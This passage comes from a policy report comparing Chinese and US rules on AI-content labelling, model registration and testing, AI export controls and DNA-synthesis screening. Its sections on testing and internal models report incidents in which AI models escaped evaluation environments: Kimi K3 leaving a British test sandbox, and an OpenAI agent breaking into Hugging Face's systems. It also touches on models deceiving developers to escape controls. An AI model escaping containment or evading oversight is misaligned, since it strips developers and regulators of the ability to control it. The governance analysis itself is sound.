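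In one large exception, a service may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record for at least six months, which could help the authorities trace the user but does not warn viewers. The measures also forbid people to remove labels maliciously or to provide tools for doing so, but they leave penalties to other laws. Regulators have some leverage before a service opens, because companies must explain their labelling when they register their algorithms or undergo a safety assessment.

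### What American law requires

In federal law, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent if this causes harm or is meant to. The ban includes digital forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from real images. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, as the National Law Review (2026) reports, platforms have also had to operate a removal process. They must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The act does not require labels, and it covers only intimate images, so it does not apply to a fake video of a fully clothed politician.

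California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It originally covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that an amendment removed the threshold on 30 September. The act now covers almost any generative AI system open to the public in California. Providers must embed hidden data in images, video and audio to identify the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual file. They must also offer a free tool for reading the data. Text is exempt, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes, and systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

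The same amendment dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. Its author, State Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that everything without one is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for a consumer to learn where content came from. By dropping the requirement, California moved away from the kind of label that Chinese viewers are most likely to notice.

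From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data, meaning information about a file's origin and later changes. Platforms must show users what they find and may not knowingly strip the data if they can technically avoid doing so. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A single violation lasting 30 days would bring a penalty of $150,000, which is small for a large platform, but the total could be much higher if courts counted each file as a violation. Washington State starts similar labelling in January 2027, and Oregon and New York could follow, according to KALW's *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California* (2026).

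| Rule | Who must comply | What they must mark or remove | Technical means | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, AI services | Services that generate content for the public in China | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Visible label where content might mislead; "AIGC" metadata; optional watermark | Set by other laws |
| China, platforms | Platforms in China where users post content | Content with a hidden label, a user's declaration or traces of AI | Metadata check and a notice beside the post | Set by other laws |
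| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish the images, and platforms that host them | Intimate images published without consent, real or forged | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Prison for publishers; action by the Federal Trade Commission against platforms |
| California, AI services | Providers of systems open to the public in California | Images, video and audio | Hidden provenance data and a free tool to read them | $5,000 per violation per day |
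| California, platforms (from January 2027) | Platforms with over two million monthly users | Content with provenance data in a recognised format | Detecting, displaying and preserving the data | $5,000 per violation per day |

American states have less freedom to regulate political deepfakes. California passed three laws on them in 2024. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive content in the months before an election, and another banned people from distributing certain deceptive election material. A federal judge blocked both, finding that the ban violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and that the platform law conflicted with a federal statute shielding platforms from liability for what users post. The third law is narrower and requires campaigns to disclose when they have altered their material with AI.

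The federal government has also tried to restrict state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California still put its act into force the following August and widened it at the end of September.

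### One video in both systems

Suppose someone in Shanghai uses a Chinese service to make a ten-second video in which the head of an American bank announces that the bank has run out of money. The service adds a notice to the opening frames and an AIGC field to the metadata. The user then posts the video on an American platform.

The visible notice will remain after the upload unless the user removes it. Americans who cannot read Chinese may recognise the letters "AI", although the standard lets the service write "artificial intelligence" in Chinese instead. But the user could trim the first few seconds or request a copy without the visible notice. That copy would still carry the hidden label, since the exception covers only the visible one.

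Hidden labels are easy to lose too. A screen recording creates a new file without the original metadata, and many programs discard metadata when they compress or convert a video. Watermarks in principle last longer because they are part of the picture, but the committee's analysis describes them as relatively easy to strip with screenshot tools, compression software and image editors.

If the AIGC field does reach the American platform, the platform may have no duty to read it. China's rules do not apply to services outside China. California's platform rule will cover only data that follow "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". In practice this probably means C2PA, the provenance standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. A Chinese company might argue that a mandatory national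 standard in a country with over a billion internet users also qualifies. However, platforms only have to display data that reliably indicate where content came from, and anyone can type a false entry into an unsigned AIGC field. The ban on stripping data also applies only to recognised formats, so a platform could lawfully delete the field.

The bank would have to ask the platform to remove the video under the platform's policies or sue under other laws. If the video were instead an intimate forgery of the bank's chief executive, the 48-hour duty would apply regardless of the video's origin or metadata.

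A video going the other way would have a slightly better chance of getting a label. If an American service had attached C2PA data but no AIGC field, a Chinese platform might not recognise the data. But the platform would still have to warn viewers if the user declared the video synthetic or if it detected other traces of AI, which California's rule for platforms does not require.

### Can the two formats work together?

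A C2PA record lists the tool that made a file and any recorded edits. The company that makes or edits the file signs the record cryptographically, so software can detect later changes to the record or the file. The signature cannot prevent someone from deleting the whole record, so Eddan Katz of Encypher, a company that verifies AI content, was only half right in describing such data to KALW as "a tamper-proof nutrition label".

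One file can carry both the Chinese AIGC label and C2PA metadata. The Chinese standard allows only one AIGC label per file, but its text does not forbid other metadata. A C2PA signature normally covers the rest of the file, so the service should write the AIGC field before signing. If the video then passes through a Chinese platform, which must add its own details to the metadata, the signature will no longer match unless the platform signs the new version too.

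Converting one format to the other is harder, because they do not record all the same information. The AIGC field names the producer and numbers the file, as California requires. California also requires the system's version and the time of creation, but the AIGC field has no dedicated place for them. It does have reserved space where a company can add a digital signature. Agreeing on a shared format, or on how to translate between the two, would be a modest technical project, and it is the main thing a negotiated text could add here.

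Some Chinese companies may adopt California's requirements to keep access to its market, even without an agreement or any reciprocal step by Beijing. The act covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state, wherever the developer is based, though California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. From January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly provide Californians with models that leave out the hidden disclosures. A Chinese developer that distributes its image or video models through an American site would then have a commercial reason to comply.

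### Different motives, and no sign of an answer

The aims of the deep synthesis provisions include promoting "socialist core values" and protecting national security. China Daily (2024) reported that the draft labelling rules were meant to protect national security and public interests. Beijing also had more ordinary concerns. *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, mentions deepfakes, fraud, false information and academic dishonesty. Still, the rules cover written text and require records to be kept of people who ask for unlabelled files, which suits a government that wants to control what circulates online.

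Californian legislators were more concerned with harm to individuals. The committee's analysis describes how fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school in February 2024. It also describes a fraud in Hong Kong that cost a company $25.6 million, in which an employee joined a video call where every other participant was a deepfake. It claims that fake audio influenced Slovakia's 2023 election, but the evidence is weak, because the candidate whose voice was faked might have lost anyway.

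Both governments therefore want to prevent fraud, and neither needs the other's cooperation to benefit from its own rules. Nothing in the public explanations of these laws suggests that either government was responding to the other. China published its draft in September 2024, after California's legislature had passed the original act. The committee attributes the 2026 amendment to complaints from interested groups, advances in provenance technology and the risk that platforms would ignore non-standard labels.

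California's coordination with the European Union is much better documented. The state timed its start date to coincide with the EU's, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*, and Becker called the coordination unprecedented. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) reports that the chairs of the European working group on marking and detection publicly said the two sets of rules were aligned. Chinese and American officials could have coordinated in private, but the simpler explanation is that their rules are parallel domestic measures. If so, each country's rules should last as long as they are useful at home, whatever happens to the other's.

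### Ordinary misuse and state influence operations

Labels work best with people who are not trying to evade them. Someone who shares a striking video without knowing that it is synthetic may stop when a notice appears. A fraudster can evade labels by recording the screen or by disabling the labeling code in a downloadable model. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not depend on labels, but a victim has to find the image first, and copies can spread widely in the 48 hours that platforms have to remove it after a request. It is too early to measure compliance with California's platform rule.

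People can also use labels to deceive. According to the committee's analysis, someone can feed a real video into an AI system and get it back unchanged except for a watermark that marks it as synthetic. A government accused of an atrocity could do this to cast doubt on genuine footage.

Neither country's labelling rules do much to limit governments' own use of synthetic media. They apply to AI services that the public can use, so an intelligence agency can avoid them by running a model privately. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions exempt lawfully authorised activities of American intelligence agencies. Each government could enforce its rules strictly at home while sending unlabelled forgeries to the other's public. If Becker is right that people take unlabelled content for authentic, widespread labelling might make those forgeries more convincing. The two governments could promise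 not to target each other with forgeries, but that promise would be hard to verify because a government can hide its role by using contractors and fake accounts.

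## Registration and testing of AI models

Chinese companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and New York requires developers of frontier models to register with the state. China built its system mainly to control the content AI services give the public, whereas the American state laws concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so a model could comply with one kind of rule but not the other.

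### How a Chinese service gets approval

China's system began with recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos or articles a user sees. Since March 2022, companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the regulator and assess their safety. In January 2023, the deep synthesis provisions extended the filing duty to services that generate content and to the companies that supply their technology, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of AI regulation by the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

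Rules written for generative AI followed that August. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in China. Among other things, they forbid content that incites subversion, damages the national image or spreads terrorism. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China.

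A company that wants to launch a chatbot now goes through roughly these steps:

1. It files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration's central office.
2. It checks its training data and tests the model's answers against a national standard.
3. It files the service itself through the provincial cyberspace office.
4. When the national regulator completes the filing, it adds the service to a public list.
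5. The company displays the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page.

In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the term "dual filing" for the requirement to file the algorithm and the service separately. If a company's app only calls a model that someone else has filed, the company registers with the local office instead.

The test standard took effect in November 2025. According to 24.kg's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, companies must check that at least 96 per cent of their training material is "safe", which excludes material about subverting the state, violence and discrimination. Before launch, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the prompts that testers use to draw out prohibited answers. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading AI developers, helped write the standard.

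A 95 per cent refusal rate may be good enough for controlling political content, where a single forbidden answer rarely matters much, but it would be a poor standard for instructions on making a pathogen. If a model answered one in 20 such prompts, and each failure was independent, someone who tried 20 different prompts would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

By 31 October 2026 companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that rely on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on filings for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Washington can't tell from these figures how many frontier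 models China has, because they don't count models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

Outsiders can learn little more from an individual entry. On 9 November Shanghai's regulator announced that Apple had registered its AI service for tablets and laptops, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). The announcement showed that the service was coming, but not how its model had performed in tests.

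Regulators enforce the filing rules. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, describes a national campaign against unfiled models and other abuses. By June 2025, platforms under the direction of Shanghai's regulator had removed more than 820,000 items and over 2,700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

Rules issued in September 2025 also require most network operators to report larger security incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours. A separate guide for generative AI recommends immediate reporting of serious failures that recur five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could harm society. Its examples are large data leaks and grave violations of socialist values, so incident reporting also partly concerns content.

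### From content to dangerous capability

Chinese officials have begun to address dangers closer to those that worry American legislators. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published a second version of its AI safety framework in 2025 that discussed loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds a warning that AI is starting to improve itself at an accelerating pace, which might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. It also includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents. But the framework is guidance and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

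Testing for these dangers is less developed than the guidance. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), but this covers only one developer's models. The authorities have also started to build a national safety benchmark. The risks it addresses include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements by a model), according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026), but these have little to do with whether a model could help make a weapon.

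Beijing could extend its existing system of mandatory registration and testing to AI safety. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, explains that regulators first built the system to protect their control of information, then used the same tools for labelling rules and companion chatbots. They are now developing safeguards for agents. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, thinks they could easily adapt the system to restrict models for safety reasons. That is probably true of the procedure, but testers who know how to check political answers may not know how to measure a model's ability to break into a network.

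Some Chinese executives doubt that their models are dangerous enough to need such tests. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". But Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke out of a testing environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute, though the model did not try to attack other companies' websites.

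### State laws and federal promises

In the United States, the main requirements for AI developers come from state law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As enacted, its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

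When these companies release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not require companies to pass a test or get approval before releasing a model.

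New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting period of about 72 hours, according to GCSP. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, but *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) reported that developers would have to register from November 2026. Because New York registers developers, not each public service as China does, its register will not show when a company has a new model.

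Neither requirement to publish a plan ensures that the plan works. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would add independent auditors. A neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test models against them before release. American sites could host a Chinese open model only if it had passed. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to take American safety tests even without an agreement between the governments, although the developers could still distribute their models elsewhere.

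Federal testing of AI models is voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with developers. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design a framework under which companies would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. GCSP notes that the order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would set a computing threshold for the most powerful models, but Congress has not passed it.

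Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to a voluntary accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor could catch problems that a company misses or hides. However, a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law, and the accord gives China no right to see the auditor's findings.

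### Limits on foreign access

The federal government has more power over models than these voluntary arrangements suggest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models, according to a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen. The bulletin's 6 July issue reported that the department had revoked the order. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, as Fortune (2026) noted, so the order was more disruptive for American allies than for China. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences.

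MacCarthy argues that export controls have become a de facto licensing system in which officials decide which models go to the public and which go only to approved users. That may overstate the power, which the department used against Anthropic for a few weeks at most. But other governments now know that Washington can suddenly cut off a model they depend on.

China's leading models have been harder to cut off because many are open-weight. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* treated the report as suggestive but inconclusive, because it relied on three unnamed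 sources and it was unclear whether limits would take effect. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) recounts that ten days after the meetings became public, Xi urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

Beijing has good reasons to keep models open. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly compensates for China's shortage of computing power. Chinese ministries and armed forces can also run an open model offline, where no foreign company can switch it off. In May, a Chinese law professor proposed a three-tier compromise in which developers would file basic models, submit frontier models to security assessments and export controls, and generally keep the most sensitive models closed.

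The Commerce Ministry's proposal of 16 October resembles that compromise. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporting the weights or core technology of a large model would require a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it;
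- it has at least two trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold. The third could apply to many more, because the draft names no single ranking.

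The proposal would also ban exports of some AI technology. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would include systems that generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government networks.

The July report was therefore right about the direction of policy, but Beijing has not banned the open release of its best models. In December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal that exempted technology already in the public domain. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that open-source exports could get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether such licences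 would give officials real control or amount to little more than paperwork, which will matter more than where the thresholds are set.

Exporters of the listed technologies already have to register with the ministry and identify the recipient and intended use, though it is still unclear which activities count as exports. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may include publishing weights online.

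Companies may be adjusting early. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to attack networks. The government's signals probably encouraged this, but Alibaba had already kept an earlier flagship closed when it could make money by selling access.

There is also little evidence that Beijing was responding to Washington's June order. The three-tier proposal came before the order, and the ministry's stated reasons were misuse and human control. ChinaTalk sees protecting intellectual property as another motive. The ministry did say it had consulted international practice, and its computing threshold matches the one in a 2023 American executive order and in SB 53. But Beijing appears to have simply borrowed a useful number, since it did not make its controls depend on what Washington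 does next.

The table shows which of these rules applied in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese algorithm and service filing | In force | Filing and content tests before a public launch in China |
| Chinese export registration | In force since 16 October 2026 | Reporting exports of the listed technologies |
| Chinese export licences and bans | Draft; comments closed on 15 November | Approval for some exports and a ban on others |
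| TC260 safety framework | Guidance | Nothing binding |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety plans and risk summaries; incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration from November 2026; main duties from 1 January 2027 | Registration of developers; incident reports in about 72 hours |
| Federal access before release | Voluntary | Up to 30 days' access if the company agrees |
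| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

### A model that can break into networks

Suppose a Chinese company and an American company each finish a frontier model that can find unknown flaws in common software and exploit them without human help. At first, each company uses its model only internally.

The Chinese company does not have to file anything under the 2023 measures because it is not serving the public. If the American company is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full, it must send California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The federal government learns about the model only if the company tells it or an intelligence agency finds out. So either model could be in use for weeks before any regulator received a report on it.

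Both companies then prepare to release their models. The Chinese company files its chatbot with a regulator and shows that it refuses prohibited questions. The regulator could approve the chatbot without discovering that the model can break into a bank. If the company also wants to publish the weights abroad, it may have to register the export. Under the draft rules, it would need a licence, or could not export the model at all if the model's ability to carry out attacks reached the limits for a ban. But WAM's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports that the domestic rules don't require a company to file anything before it just posts a model on a site such as GitHub.

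The American company publishes a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model. If it joins the federal scheme, government testers could have up to 30 days before release to measure the model's hacking ability. US officials would then know more about this danger than Chinese officials would learn from a content test. If the company declined to join, US officials might have to rely on the public summary.

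Each rival's public records offer a different view:

| | What Chinese regulators receive | What China publishes | What American authorities receive | What Americans can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a model | A filing before public launch | The service's name and filing number | Notice before release only if the company volunteers it | The developer's report at release |
| Test results | Results of content tests | No routine publication | Fuller results if the company shares them | A summary of risk assessments |
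| Safety plans | Material in the filing | No routine publication | The developer's published plan | The same plan, with sensitive details removed |
| Incidents | Reports, some within four hours | Occasional enforcement news | Reports to California, and to New York from 2027 | Anonymised Californian summaries from 2027 |

Beijing can learn much about American safety practices from what companies publish. Washington would learn little from China's registry, but if a Chinese company published a model's weights, American specialists could test the model themselves. They could not test a closed model as thoroughly, and they could not examine a model that the company used only internally.

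Stricter Chinese export controls would therefore deprive Washington and other outsiders of one of the best ways to check what Chinese models can do. But keeping dangerous weights private would protect Americans too, according to Ding and Anderson, who cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

### Are the two systems converging?

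GCSP argues that governments are beginning to agree about four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also sees agreement on testing before release, prompt incident reporting, and a threshold near 10²⁶ operations. The documents increasingly use similar language, but the duties behind it differ much more.

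California and China's draft use the same computing threshold but would regulate different models. The threshold captures the largest American models but, as of October, no released Chinese ones. Kimi K3 was capable enough to escape a British test environment, yet it would not have met the computing threshold. China's draft still covers the model because of its number of parameters.

Enforcement also differs. Beijing can stop a public service from launching, but it uses that power mainly to control content. California can fine a company for failing to publish a safety plan or report an incident, but it cannot refuse permission to release a model. Federal export controls can keep foreigners from getting a model, but they don't necessarily make it safer for Americans.

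The most serious gap concerns models inside companies, where a loss of control could begin before anyone outside knew the model existed. In July 2026, according to The Korea Times, an OpenAI agent escaped from an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SB 53, as enacted, requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, but a break-in that hurt nobody might fit neither category. China's 2023 measures do not apply to purely internal use.

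For now, these are parallel domestic measures. Sheehan recommends that the two countries also tell each other about their safety practices, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Without such information, he argues, leaders will assume that the other side is neglecting safety to win the race. Exchanging testing methods could ease that fear without a treaty. A treaty could also require disclosure of dangerous internal models, but checking the disclosures would run into the transparency–security trade-off.

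## Screening of DNA synthesis orders

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so testing AI models will not prevent every misuse. But someone who uses a model for advice on making a pathogen still needs genetic material, which many biologists order from companies that make DNA to a customer's design. If those companies check what they are making and for whom, they may stop an attack regardless of which country's model the attacker used.

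### How a supplier checks an order

DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, and a customer orders a piece by sending the supplier its sequence as text. A supplier that screens its orders takes roughly these steps:

1. It checks who the customer is and whether the customer has a plausible need for the material.
2. Its software compares the order with sequences of concern, meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
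3. If the software finds a match, a specialist examines the sequence, the customer's institution and the intended use.
4. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information or refuses.
5. It keeps a record and may report a suspicious order to the authorities.

Many matches are innocent, since customers such as vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of a virus. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that checking a near match takes up a highly paid employee's time, and that the cost of screening stays roughly fixed while DNA gets cheaper. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year and its software flags 1 per cent of them. If each review takes two hours, the supplier needs 2,000 hours of expert time a year even if every customer is honest. That is about one full-time employee, whose salary a competitor can save by skipping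 the reviews.

### What AI changes

AI could give more people the knowledge to attempt an attack. *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (EIN Presswire, 2026), from an Australian campaign for screening, cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that general-purpose systems can now give expert-level guidance on building biological weapons. It adds that one model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

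Answering questions well is easier than getting an experiment to work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND of a 2025 study in which novices did laboratory work with help from language models, which often gave them wrong advice. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of 2025, but less so about later ones.

AI can also design genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that in August 2026 researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute published the genomes of 16 working AI-designed viruses, all of which infect bacteria. Screening software that looks for known threats is less reliable when a sequence resembles nothing on its list. The same article describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past screening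 software in computer tests. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies shipped fixes before it appeared.

The software will need more such fixes. Monrad and colleagues (2026) accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, even though they write for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on it.

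### American rules reach buyers with federal money

The US health department first advised suppliers on screening in 2010 and updated the advice in 2023, but neither version was binding, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk* explains. According to the Federal Register notice (2023), one reason for the update was the spread of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

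The White House then used research funding to put pressure on suppliers. On 29 April 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which encouraged suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department page. The main technical duty was to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides for sequences of concern (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Further requirements were to follow in October 2026.

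President Trump interrupted that plan on 5 May 2025 with an order on biological research, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days. ARI welcomed this in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) because a funding condition cannot bind private buyers.

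The 90 days passed without a replacement, and it became unclear what suppliers had to do. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration had scrapped the 2024 framework, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still expected a new standard to apply from 13 October 2026. It would require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had not issued the promised guidance.

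The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy, called the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening software and the suppliers. Under the earlier arrangements, suppliers had largely attested to their own compliance.

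A laboratory that commits a violation can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's breach can count against a whole university.

These penalties only work on people who want federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from an uncertified supplier, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. The policy also takes 340 days to phase in, according to the China Science Daily report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA") (王, 2026). Specialists quoted in the report called the policy real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money to carry it out.

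Congress could pass a law that binds every supplier. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. NTI wants the sponsors to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and hopes for a law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

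Support for a law is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. According to ChinaTalk, its supporters include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Large American DNA suppliers also want a law.

### China's position

China has no mandatory national system for screening DNA orders, according to ChinaTalk. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers to register equipment and biological agents that are on official control lists, and forbids individuals to buy them. ChinaTalk thinks a few sections of the law could plausibly support a duty to screen, but that interpretation alone does not bind suppliers. A ministry or province may still have issued a narrower rule or a technical standard.

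Some large Chinese suppliers screen anyway. BGI, a genomics company based in Shenzhen, joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2017, and GenScript, another large supplier with Chinese links, is also a member. The consortium's members promise to screen orders and customers.

China has at least as much reason as the United States to require screening. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese AI models perform about as well as Western ones on tests of biological knowledge but have weaker safeguards. Customer checks would also be easier for Beijing than for most governments, because it already has systems for verifying the identity of most of its population.

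| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2010 and 2023 | Voluntary | Nobody |
| US framework of 2024 | Replaced on 5 November 2026 | Formerly, buyers with federal research money |
| NSTM-6 | Binding, in phases until October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science money, and through them certified suppliers |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Bills | Nobody yet |
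| China's Biosecurity Law | Binding, with no clear duty to screen DNA orders | Buyers of listed equipment and agents |
| Chinese national screening mandate | None, according to ChinaTalk | Nobody |
| Narrower Chinese rules or standards for gene synthesis | Not checked | Not checked |
| Consortium protocol | Voluntary | Members, by their own promise |

Neither government appears to have acted because of the other. The US framework of 2024 resulted from Biden's AI order, and the US policy of 2026 resulted from Trump's order on biological research. The new policy is only weeks old, so it is too early to look for a Chinese response.

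### Why the least careful supplier matters most

If ten suppliers each catch a bad order 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten catch an attacker's order is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An attacker who tries all ten therefore has about a 40 per cent chance of success. Adding two suppliers that each catch only half of bad orders lowers the chance that every supplier catches the order to 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.15, which raises the attacker's chance of success to about 85 per cent.

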